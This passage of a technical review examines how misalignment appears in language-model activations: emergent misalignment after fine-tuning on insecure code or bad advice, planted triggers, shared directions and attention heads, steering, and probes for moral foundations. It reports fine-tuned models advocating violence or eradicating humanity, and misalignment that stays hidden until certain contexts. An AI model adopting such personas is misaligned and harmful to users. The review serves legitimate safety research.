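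Many harmful traces have no visible turning point. For traces in which the model planned or explained the harmful act, Kakkar and colleagues examined the five sentences before it first began to do so. In 70% of these traces, those sentences contained neither a safety concern nor an excuse for complying. Their collection includes only harmful and partially harmful traces, so it cannot be used to measure how often a model starts badly and recovers.

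"Misaligned early, aligned late" is thus one of several patterns, and the evidence for it comes mainly from one small model with a planted trigger and one fine-tuned Llama. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) extracts features, such as the trend, from the sequence of probe scores. To test the pattern with such scores, researchers would need to apply one fixed probe to many traces from the same model and prompt, and compare traces that end in refusal with those that end in compliance. A decline in misalignment scores only in the traces that end in refusal would support suppression, while a decline in both groups would point to an effect of position in the trace.

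## Models fine-tuned into misalignment

Researchers can also obtain misaligned activations by fine-tuning a model, without planting a trigger or rating each trace. They train the model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as bad medical advice, and it then misbehaves on subjects the data didn't cover, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code. The model then suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). Most of its answers remained acceptable. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48.

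They also fine-tuned a model on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the effect seems to depend on what the data implies about its author's intentions. Nadaf contrasts two explanations. In the first, the model treats bad advice as evidence about who is speaking and revises a general representation of the speaker that it uses on every subject. In the second, training changes the weights in directions that improve performance on the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour too. If the first explanation is right, a representation of a "bad speaker" should exist before fine-tuning, and researchers can look for it in the activations.

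### Computing a direction from answers

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, computed the direction from 50 questions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer. The fine-tuned model read both answers to every question, and the researchers averaged its activations over the tokens of each answer. At a given layer, the direction is

v = (1/50) × Σᵢ (mᵢ − aᵢ)

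where mᵢ is the average activation over the misaligned answer to question i, and aᵢ is the average over the aligned answer. They then divided v by its length. Both answers respond to the same question, so the topic of the question largely cancels out. The content and tone of the answers do not, and Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge that the direction may encode them.

Another method compares two models instead of two answers. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, which accepts images and text, on racist comments about photographs of faces. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts and subtracted the original's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's. The resulting vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, so it mixes misalignment with the subject and style of the training data.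 Wilhelm and colleagues' reward-hacking adapters raised the same problem.

Gulati and Raval steered the model by subtracting their vector at layer 20, which lowered the average misalignment score from 70.7 to 50.4 at best, on a scale from 0 to 100. One would expect such a drop from partly undoing the fine-tuning, whatever the vector contains. A second round of fine-tuning on harmless data from another domain lowered the score further, to 40.8.

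### Do separate fine-tunes converge?

The idea that emergent misalignment has a common direction goes back to *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo et al., 2025). According to Haseeb and Tahir's summary, Soligo and colleagues found similar directions in models they had fine-tuned separately, and could suppress misaligned behaviour across models.

Similar directions would be unsurprising, because the models descend from the same original and fine-tuning changes only a small part of how they process text. Given the same good and bad answers, they should produce similar differences between the two, and the original model might as well. Using one model's direction to suppress behaviour in another is stronger evidence, because it shows that the fine-tunes depend on something they have in common, although it does not show that fine-tuning created it.

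Nadaf avoided part of this problem by measuring how fine-tuning shifted the activations in three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. After subtracting a component common to all the shifts, Nadaf obtained a similarity index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters of matching size. The index stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across the 24 layers measured.

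Random adapters are a weak comparison here because they are untrained. All three real adapters learned from conversations in which an assistant gives advice, and that format alone could move activations in a shared direction. Adapters trained on good medical, financial and sports advice would be a better baseline.

Fine-tuning also shifts a model's activations before it answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on prompts alone, before and after narrow fine-tuning. Activations on training prompts and on unrelated evaluation prompts shifted in similar directions, more so than comparisons with random vectors would predict. This shared shift could carry the misalignment to new subjects, but it could also be a general effect of fine-tuning. In the same project, they trained models on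 answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted answers caused some.

OpenAI studied the question with a sparse autoencoder, the tool Wilhelm and colleagues used to break activations into features. According to a draft by Hunter on the forum LessWrong, one feature of GPT-4o, which OpenAI named "toxic persona", became strongly active in emergently misaligned models, and steering with it affected their behaviour. The feature was active even when only 5% of the training data was incorrect and behavioural tests still found no misalignment. This is one of the few results from a large commercial model. Other features varied with the kind of training data, with obviously wrong advice activating features related to sarcasm and subtly wrong advice activating one related to understatement.

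### A "reckless speaker" subspace in the original model

To find out whether such a structure exists before fine-tuning, Nadaf extracted one from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct using the method described earlier. The model reads the same responses after a reckless system prompt and after a cautious one. It had written those responses under a neutral prompt, so the contrast involves no misbehaviour.

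Nadaf used 12 questions and 12 pairs of speaker descriptions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. One pair contrasted "dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" with "carefully cautious and helpful guidance". Averaging over the response tokens at each of 24 middle layers gave 288 difference vectors per domain (12 × 24). Nadaf defined the domain's subspace as the span of the four directions that accounted for most of them.

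The average overlap between domains was 0.513, as reported earlier, compared with a baseline of 0.00078 that is too easy to exceed. Overlap across the six pairs of domains ranged from 0.479 to 0.545, so no single pair accounts for the average. It also means that roughly half of each subspace is specific to its domain.

Nadaf then combined the four subspaces into a shared core of eight dimensions, which captured from 89% (code) to 94% (sports) of each subspace. Nadaf again gives 0.00078 as the baseline, but this is the wrong figure because the core is built from the same subspaces it is compared with. Even if the four subspaces were mutually perpendicular, with 16 dimensions in total, the best core of eight dimensions would capture half of each on average. The results are still well above 50%, but much less impressive than the stated baseline suggests.

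A reckless speaker may write in a recognisable style, so Nadaf tested whether the speaker core only captures style. Nadaf built a style core from contrasts such as formal against casual and terse against florid, and measured how much of the speaker core lies inside it. The result was 18.2%, and 9.7% for a similar core built from topics. Nadaf had set a limit of 30% in advance, and concludes that the speaker core is distinct but has some stylistic content. The style subspaces overlapped with each other across domains more than the speaker subspaces did, perhaps because formal language looks much the same in medicine and in code. That comparison cannot show whether the speaker core is just style.

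The remaining 82% is an average over eight dimensions, and the overlap is spread unevenly among them. The comparison yields eight squared cosines, which add up to 8 × 0.182 ≈ 1.46. According to Nadaf, only the first one or two are appreciable. No squared cosine can exceed 1, so two of them must account for nearly all of the sum. The speaker core therefore has one or two directions mostly within the style core and about six almost entirely outside it. If the directions that drive misbehaviour are among those one or two, the 82% figure is little help in judging whether they encode style.

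### Removing the subspace during training

The overlap scores describe what the model can represent. To test whether the representation matters for behaviour, Nadaf extracted a separate subspace of up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, by the same method. During fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, a projection removed the part of every activation that lay in this subspace:

h becomes h − QQᵀh

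The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The projection also stops gradients along these directions from reaching earlier layers. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing, so the results reflect the trained weights alone.

The table combines results from this experiment and several variants. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

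| Intervention | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Keep the main weight updates from writing into the subspace | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% with unrestricted updates |
| Remove the subspace only when the fine-tuned model answers | 36.0% less misalignment | 1.6% more with a random subspace removed |
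| Add the leading direction to the original model | 45.4% misaligned at the highest usable strength | No misalignment with a random vector |

The first result comes from 2,100 answers and three training runs. Misaligned answers disappeared on all 83 groups of test prompts. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so incoherence does not explain the change.

The two results can both hold, even though both interventions concern the same subspace. Preventing the weights from changing along the subspace still lets the activations change along it, because earlier layers can pass on different inputs, which the old weights can turn into different activations. Nadaf also trained fewer kinds of weights in this variant, so the two experiments differ in more than where the projection acts.

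The third result is that removing the subspace from a model already misaligned by fine-tuning eliminates only about a third of the misbehaviour (95% interval 17% to 52%). The misalignment may also affect the answer through routes outside the subspace, or projecting out the subspace at three layers may be too weak to block it.

To inject the leading direction, Nadaf added it to the original model's activations at increasing strengths. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. At the highest of these strengths, the original model behaved worse than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions.

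The injection experiment is good evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but weaker evidence about emergent misalignment. The direction came from system prompts that described the speaker as reckless and harmful, so adding it to the activations may have much the same effect as adding such a prompt, which would be expected to produce harmful guidance. The removal experiment is more informative because the harmful training data contained no mention of a reckless speaker.

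### What the removal experiment leaves open

Removing the subspace also eliminated the behaviour that the training data was meant to teach. Nadaf's score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although the aim was to keep it within 5 percentage points. The model may need the subspace to learn to give bad advice in even one domain, and if it has not learned that, it has nothing to generalise. The experiment therefore does not show that the subspace makes bad advice generalise to other domains.

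Nadaf warns against reading too much into the score, because it comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result. Anything that made every answer better aligned would automatically lower the score. A harmless fine-tune kept its trained behaviour under the same projection, but for the same reason this result is not independent evidence that ordinary learning was intact. Nadaf concludes that the experiment cannot distinguish removing a structure for misalignment from removing the capacity to represent a bad character.

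The test conditions might also explain the result, because the model trained without the subspace but answered with it. It may have learned to give bad advice only when the subspace was empty, with the original model's cautious behaviour returning once the subspace was restored. Testing the fine-tuned model with the projection still in place would distinguish this from a failure to learn. Such hidden misbehaviour is a realistic concern, since Dubiński and colleagues (2026), cited by Nadaf, found that common countermeasures left misalignment that reappeared in certain contexts.

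The random subspace is also a weak control. Four random directions out of 5,120 contain hardly any of the variation in the activations, whereas the extracted directions may contain a lot. Nadaf did not run a control matched for the amount of variation removed. Removing the style or topic subspace during fine-tuning would be a sensible test, since those directions are meaningful but have no obvious connection to harm.

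Nadaf tested one alternative explanation, that removing the extracted subspace might have disrupted the model's normal role in general. The subspace overlaps with an "assistant direction" that other researchers associate with this role, with an average cosine of 0.565. After Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to that direction, removing the subspace still reduced misalignment to 0.0%.

All of this comes from one model. Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed a similar structure during training in Qwen2.5 models of two other sizes and also reduced misalignment. When they instead steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the steering. Their result came from a single run for each condition, but it shows that whether misalignment falls or rises can depend on the method.

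The control that led researchers to interpret emergent misalignment in moral terms does not work on Nadaf's model either. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after fine-tuning on the same code framed as educational. Nadaf found some sign that intent matters in the first training step, after which misaligned answers were slightly more probable with insecure code than with the educational version. But a first step on harmless chat increased their probability more than a first step on either kind of code.

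### Attention heads in common

Fine-tuned models may share a misalignment direction but compute it differently. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which independently collect information from earlier positions. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct has 36 layers with 16 heads each. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of it, one each on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, and asked which heads produce the misalignment direction.

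Researchers copied the output of one attention head from a fine-tuned model into the original model, left everything else unchanged, and measured how far the final prompt token's activation at layer 23 moved towards the misalignment direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in earlier layers. Two heads in layer 21 and one in layer 18 were among the five with the largest effect in every fine-tuned model.

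Chance cannot explain why the same three heads appear in all three lists. If each model's top five were chosen at random from 368 heads, the expected number of heads in all three lists would be 5³/368², or about 0.0009. All the selected heads are in layers 17 to 22, but choosing at random from only the 96 heads in those layers would still give an expected number of just 0.014. A more plausible rival explanation is that certain heads respond strongly to any fine-tuning on questions and answers. Checking whether the same three heads are in the top five of a model trained on good advice would test this.

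The five selected heads also account for only part of the shift towards the direction. Copying all five into the original model reproduced about 22% of the average shift for the medical fine-tune, 48% for finance and 52% for sports.

To test the effect on behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each fine-tuned model's five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced, continuously as the model wrote its answers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers out of 144 per condition.

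| Fine-tune | No replacement | Selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced, average of ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads did better than all ten random sets in all three models, without making the answers less coherent. The medical result is the least certain. There, the selected heads beat random heads by 10.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2. All the figures come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

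The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer as the selected sets, but fine-tuning may have changed the random heads much less. Restoring the most heavily altered heads would undo more of the fine-tuning, whether or not those heads were related to the misalignment direction. Using random heads that fine-tuning had changed as much as the selected ones would rule out this explanation.

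Haseeb and Tahir also replaced the outputs of the three common heads in one fine-tuned model with those from another. They then measured how much the replacements restored the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones. On average, outputs from another fine-tune restored between 59% and 119% of what the model's own heads contributed to that preference. The heads therefore have similar effects in models trained on different subjects.

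The researchers used answer pairs from the medical fine-tune to compute the directions for every model, including the finance and sports models. Because all the models processed the same texts, the resulting directions were bound to be somewhat similar. This problem affects the replacement experiment less, because each model generated its own answers during the test. Computing each direction from the model's own answers would show how much of the agreement on heads depends on the shared text.

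### One direction or several

The fine-tuned models that converge were all trained on bad advice. Hunter compared a wider range of six models, all based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and got a different result. Three were trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and bad medical advice, respectively. A fourth was an independent replication of the medical model. Hunter trained the other two, one on malicious data and one on helpful but profanity-filled answers.

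The steering vectors for the six models form three groups. Cosine similarity is 0.853 between the two medical vectors, 0.746 between finance and sports, and 0.412 between profanity and malice. Similarities between groups are near zero or negative, such as −0.235 between medical advice and profanity. The average medical vector is 100.2° from the average of the profanity and malice vectors. Hunter infers that emergent misalignment has several independent mechanisms.

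"Independent" is slightly inaccurate for a cosine of −0.235. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of only 0.016, so these vectors point away from each other much more than chance would predict. Real activations vary in fewer effective dimensions, which makes larger cosines more likely, but the measured relation is still negative.

Other factors could have produced the groups. Hunter took each vector from the layer where steering worked best, and that layer varied slightly between models. Each kind of data was used in only one training run, apart from the medical replication. Hunter trained both models in the third group, so the groups partly reflect differences in laboratory and training methods. The draft is also inconsistent. Its introduction describes a dominant shared component that explains 60–80% of the similarity structure, but later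 parts report overwhelming evidence against any shared core.

The steering results further complicate the claim of separate mechanisms. By Hunter's measure, the profanity and malice vectors were 57–64% effective on the finance, sports and medical models, but vectors from those models were only 12–15% effective on the profanity and malice models. Two vectors at nearly a right angle can therefore both raise the same misalignment score. This may be because the score covers many kinds of bad answer. Hunter notes that the model trained on profanity was verbally aggressive but mostly remained informative. If aggression and dangerous medical advice both count as misalignment, a single score can't distinguish between them.

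Domingues and colleagues measured how much a single number hides. Their benchmark scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each, which gave 104 fine-tunes, and compared every one with its original. The shift in a behaviour b is

Δ_b = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

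where r and r′ are the rates of that behaviour before and after fine-tuning. A value of 1 means that the fine-tuned model always shows the behaviour, and 0 means no change.

Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight standard questions, the largest difference in any one behaviour was typically 0.28. Resampling the test questions for a single model gave a difference of only 0.07. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero on the standard questions, but discrimination shifted by 0.18. Behaviour profiles were more alike at high overall misalignment rates, perhaps because they had less room to differ.

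These behavioural results do not directly establish the number of directions. One direction can produce several profiles if some behaviours appear after a small push and others only after a large one. The models may also differ in how easily they show each behaviour, and at least 693 of the 1,317 pairs compare different models, since 13 fine-tunes per model allow at most 624 same-model pairs. Different profiles in fine-tunes of a single model, at the same overall rate, would be better evidence for several directions.

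The conflict over medical advice is harder to dismiss. In Nadaf's Qwen model, the medical, finance and sports fine-tunes moved activations in nearly the same way. In Hunter's Llama models, the medical vectors were clearly separate from finance and sports. The conflict could come from the model families or from the methods, since Nadaf measured shifts at fixed layers and Hunter compared steering vectors from varying layers. Applying one method to both families would show whether the difference in methods caused the disagreement. The evidence for a single direction is currently strongest for bad advice in Qwen models and does not extend to everything researchers call emergent misalignment.

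Some models hardly show the effect. The average shift over all behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, but 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8-27B is an exception because of its unusual architecture, only part of which the adapters reached. Fine-tuning on the same prompts with acceptable answers caused almost no misalignment in any model, so the effect depended on the harmful content of the answers.

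### Is misalignment unusually low-dimensional?

Researchers who claim that misalignment has a common direction often also claim that it occupies few dimensions. Gulati and Raval applied a method related to PCA to their fine-tuned model's final-token activations from misaligned responses. They conclude that harmful behaviour lies in a low-dimensional subspace, because the first ten components accounted for 60–70% of the variance.

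That conclusion requires a comparison with harmless responses, which they do not report. Activations from a narrow set of prompts often concentrate in a few directions, whatever the model is doing. If acceptable responses to the same prompts also had 60–70% of their variance in ten components, the figure would reflect the model and the test set rather than misalignment. Their formula, as written, also does not subtract the mean activation, so part of the concentration may come from a component shared by all activations.

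In Nadaf's data, a harmless difference in style is about as low-dimensional as the reckless-speaker contrast, which Nadaf associates with misalignment. The stable rank of a set of vectors indicates roughly how many directions matter, and is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It ranged from 2.01 to 2.33 for the reckless-speaker contrast, depending on the domain, and from 2.15 to 2.47 for style. Topic was somewhat higher, at 2.80 to 4.31.

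The design contributes to these low values. Each set of 288 vectors comes from only 12 pairs of prompts, and a pair's activations in neighbouring layers tend to be similar. The speaker descriptions also all used the same sentence frame. More varied descriptions might have required more dimensions, so the choice of four dimensions per domain does not measure how complex misalignment is.

A low dimension would still be useful in practice, because a monitor or an intervention would have fewer directions to handle. But it could not show that those directions are moral ones.

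### Answers rather than reasoning

This line of work has an advantage over most studies of reasoning traces because it includes interventions. Removing or adding a particular direction in the activations changed how models behaved on new questions, while random directions had little or no effect. The changes also occurred in answers that the models wrote themselves, so the directions are unlikely to describe only the text that a model reads.

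None of these experiments shows that misaligned reasoning has its own region, because none recorded reasoning. Nadaf averaged over neutral responses that the model read behind different system prompts. Haseeb and Tahir averaged over finished answers and then traced heads at the end of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues used only prompts. In the causal tests, judges rated answers that the models wrote without a chain of thought. These results therefore don't show whether a direction that makes answers reckless acts during long reasoning or only when the model sets the tone of its reply.

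Chua and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in reasoning models. Domingues and colleagues cite this work and name reasoning traces as a possible extension of their own benchmark. A direct test would be to identify the reckless-speaker subspace in a reasoning model, fine-tune the model on bad advice, and then remove the subspace only while the model reasons. If the answers improved, the subspace would have to affect the reasoning. Removing it only during the answer would serve as a comparison, and removing a style subspace at the same positions would show whether removing any meaningful subspace had the same effect.

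## Unmodified models: moral judgements and harmful requests

Researchers who plant a trigger in a model or fine-tune it on harmful data create the difference they then measure. Models without such changes also separate texts by moral content, and the evidence covers dozens of models with up to 70 billion parameters. In nearly all of these studies, though, the model reads someone else's text and writes no reasoning of its own.

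### Crossing two factors

A single contrast between good and bad examples cannot separate the effects of two features that vary together. Suppose that framing a moral question in terms of a rule adds a vector s to the activation, and that asking about a permissible action adds a vector p. The activations for rule-framed questions about permissible actions and consequence-framed questions about impermissible ones then differ by s + p, and no analysis of those examples can determine how much comes from each. Ramjee's experiment has this problem because the token [T] accompanied every immoral chain of reasoning and no moral one.

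Shi avoided it by using all four combinations in equal numbers. Half of the rule-framed questions and half of the consequence-framed ones concern permissible actions. The vector p therefore contributes equally to the average for each framing, and subtracting one average from the other cancels p and leaves only s. Likewise, subtracting the average for one verdict from the average for the other leaves only p.

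The scenarios come from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101, three existing collections of moral examples. A typical rule-framed question cites a social rule and asks whether the action is acceptable. The consequence-framed version asks the same question after "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Shi fitted one logistic probe to the framing and another to the verdict, and used their weights as directions.

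In Qwen2.5-7B, scores along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict. Scores along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear because they come from the 720 examples used to fit the probes. With 720 examples in 3,584 dimensions, arbitrary labels balanced across verdicts could have produced a similar pattern. Both probes were 100% accurate on 240 held-out questions, which is better evidence.

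The verdict probe scored perfectly, even though Qwen's own answers to the benchmark questions were right only 61.3% of the time. The model may encode the right verdict and then give a different answer, but the wording of the questions could also give the verdict away. Shi compared the framing probe with classifiers that use only the words, but reports no such comparison for verdicts.

Crossing also removes only the factors the researcher crossed. Shi acknowledges that the framings are not balanced within each collection, so a scenario's collection partly predicts its framing. The framing direction may therefore contain some of the differences between collections, such as the one between Social Chemistry's short rules and Moral Stories' narratives.

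### Pushing along the framing direction

Shi also added the directions to Qwen's activations at the last token of the prompt. The answer score was the log of the total probability of words such as "acceptable" and "yes", minus the same quantity for "unacceptable" and "no". For rule-framed questions, adding the framing direction raised this score by 2.03 when the action was permissible, which multiplies the odds of an "acceptable" answer by about 7.6, and by 2.88 when it was impermissible. For consequence-framed questions, subtracting the direction lowered the score by 0.64 for permissible actions and 1.38 for impermissible ones.

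An equally strong push along the verdict direction raised the score for rule-framed questions about permissible actions by only 1.11. The direction that carried almost no information about the verdict therefore influenced the model's answer more than the direction fitted to the verdict. Two directions can give independent readings and still affect the same behaviour.

The sign of the effect is uncertain. In the main test, the push raised the score for rule-framed permissible questions by 2.03. In a separate test of ten neighbouring layers, a push of the same strength at the same layer lowered that score by 1.08. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

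Shi uses ten scenarios in which the two framings call for opposite answers to argue that the direction does more than make every answer more permissive. In one scenario, a doctor has a single dose of a drug and must choose between a child and an older patient who was first in the queue. Steering raised the number of correct rule-framed answers from four to seven out of ten and left the number of correct consequence-framed answers at eight. But the scores of the consequence-framed answers also rose, by 2.61 on average. A uniform push towards "acceptable" would produce the same counts if those answers had started too far from the threshold to flip.

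Removing the two directions had almost no selective effect on the answers. The model can evidently reach its verdict without them.

### Where the framing direction stops working

Shi tested whether the framing probe transfers to new groups of questions by leaving out each group in turn, fitting the probe on the rest and testing it on the omitted group. Accuracy was 100% on Social Chemistry, 90% on Moral Stories, 100% on the commonsense part of ETHICS and 51.7% on the deontology part, which concerns excuses for not doing one's duty. Shi reports an average of 96.7%, which excludes the deontology questions. Including them lowers the average to 85.4%.

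The wording of the questions explains the failure. In the deontology questions, both framings begin with "Given that" and an excuse, and only the end of the question differs. The probe worked where the templates were similar and failed where they changed, as one would expect of a probe that relies on wording.

Shi replies that the direction is still present, because the direction fitted without these questions has a cosine similarity of 0.835 with the one fitted on all the data. But the two fits share most of their training data, so they would probably be similar anyway.

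When Shi gave the model neutral prompts, its position along the framing direction had no detectable correlation with the style of moral reasoning it then used (r = −0.056, p = 0.79). This is the study's only test comparing the direction with reasoning the model produced. The r and p values imply a sample of only about 25 prompts, which is too small to rule out a moderate correlation.

### Directions for different kinds of wrong

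In psychology, moral foundations theory holds that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) fitted a separate probe for each of six concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences. Each pair contained a morally charged sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic.

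The models were three versions of OLMo, an open model family from the research institute Ai2, with up to 7.3 billion parameters. None had received instruction or safety training. All six probes were almost perfectly accurate, but with only 16 test sentences per foundation, accuracy is not very informative. The angles between the probe directions are more useful.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the cosines between pairs of the six probes were all positive and averaged 0.26, an angle of about 75°. They would be close to 1 if the model had one general direction for morality, and close to 0 if it represented the foundations as unrelated.

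A short calculation shows what 0.26 means. Suppose each unit vector wᵢ has a part in common with the others and a part of its own:

wᵢ = a·c + uᵢ

Here c is a unit vector that all six directions share, and the parts uᵢ are perpendicular to c and to each other, so the cosine between any two directions is a². An average cosine of 0.26 means that the shared part accounts for about a quarter of each direction's squared length, and the rest is specific to that direction's foundation.

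### Is the common part moral?

Any comparison of charged text with neutral text might produce a common part, so Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the common part is specific to morality relative to this control.

In a variant of the control, all six non-moral probes used the same 40 neutral sentences instead of a matched sentence for each example. Their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for the moral probes. A poor choice of neutral examples can therefore produce a stronger "shared direction" than moral content does.

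Even the careful version is an easy test to pass, because tense, number and topic are unrelated, whereas care, fairness and loyalty are all kinds of moral concern. Six kinds of sport would presumably have a common part too. A harder control would use six kinds of misfortune that are nobody's fault, such as storms and illnesses. It would also address Reblitz-Richardson's worry that the common part may reflect emotional charge rather than morality.

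A more troubling result came when Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions from an independent set of short moral scenarios, five for each foundation, using a simple difference in means. The old and new directions for the same foundation had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. By the same method, the directions for different foundations within the original dataset, such as care and fairness, were more alike, with an average cosine of 0.41.

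Reblitz-Richardson treats the positive values as a successful replication, and they are higher than random directions would give. Using five scenarios also makes the estimate noisy, which lowers the cosine between datasets, while using the same neutral sentences throughout a dataset raises the cosine within it. Even so, the source of the sentences seems to have affected these directions at least as much as the foundation did.

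### Dilemmas

Reblitz-Richardson also used 300 dilemmas that each set two foundations against each other. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. For each of the 15 pairs of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a new probe to tell that pair's dilemmas from neutral text, then measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane spanned by the directions for the two foundations.

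On average, this share was 11.8% at the best layer, compared with 4.4% for planes spanned by two foundations not in the dilemma. Dilemmas that shared a foundation were also more similar to each other (average cosine 0.273) than dilemmas that did not (0.196). The probes therefore detected some trace of each dilemma's two foundations, which contributed about equally.

Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the remaining 88% represents moral conflict itself, and that the model represents both competing claims without having settled on a judgement, but the data do not support such a specific reading. The dilemmas are short stories, while the single-foundation sentences are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson elsewhere attributes much of the remainder to this difference in style. Each dilemma probe was also trained on only 16 pairs, so part of every direction is noise. Testing stories that involve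 just one foundation would show how much of the remainder is related to conflict.

The probes contrast dilemmas with neutral text, and the model never has to decide what the nurse should do. An equal contribution from care and authority may mean only that the text mentions both.

### Larger models and ordinary writing

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed a direction for each of five moral foundations (liberty was not included), using about 200 short scenarios per category. They mainly compared moral violations with breaches of social convention, which are a closer control than neutral text because both involve somebody violating a norm.

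They also measured the sentiment of the scenarios with a word-based score. Scenarios about loyalty were more positive than those about convention, and scenarios about authority were more negative than those about convention. A single axis from pleasant to unpleasant therefore cannot explain all five directions.

The researchers then applied the directions to Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven base models, every direction separated the posts labelled with its foundation from the comparison group. The directions had separated carefully matched sentences almost perfectly, but on this ordinary writing the differences were modest, from 0.16 to 0.71 on a scale comparable to Cohen's d. If the groups differed only in their means, this would correspond to an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.69. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each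 model and foundation.

Both studies of moral foundations found that the structure arises before instruction tuning. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the smallest OLMo model through early training and found that the average cosine between foundations rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. Predicting ordinary text is apparently enough to produce moral directions, so finding them in a model is not evidence that anyone has aligned it.

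Instruction tuning does not consistently strengthen the directions either. Yu and colleagues found that it increased the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.35 and for sanctity in Mistral-7B by 0.25, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. If this separation measured alignment, the results would imply that instruction tuning made Qwen less aligned.

The researchers draw different conclusions about human moral psychology. Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as support for the view that morality has several irreducible parts, against the view that all wrongs are forms of harm. But Reblitz-Richardson's probes for tense and topic also pointed in separate directions. A model can probably distinguish any subjects that people write about differently, even if the subjects have a common root. Reblitz-Richardson also found no sign of a grouping that moral foundations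 theory predicts, with care, fairness and liberty on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. That test was weak because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10.

Yu and colleagues also steered the models while they answered a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral foundation, the answers changed roughly in proportion to the steering strength. The researchers had chosen the layer to steer in each model by how closely its answers tracked steering strength, which accounts for some of this regularity. The directions appear to influence a model's stated values, but questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to its behaviour in other tasks.

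### Harmful statements and the word "not"

All the directions above depend on labels that a researcher supplied. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used a method that needs no labels to fit its probe. Contrast-consistent search takes a statement, appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another, and records the activations for both. A probe gives the copies probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

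L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if the statement is either true or false. The second term is small when at least one of them is close to 0, which penalizes a probe that keeps the first term small by outputting 0.5 for everything.

The researchers applied this to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models, from 110 million to 9 billion parameters. To measure whether a probe treats the two statements as opposites, they defined a contradiction index:

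CI = p⁺(safe) × p⁺(harmful) + p⁻(safe) × p⁻(harmful)

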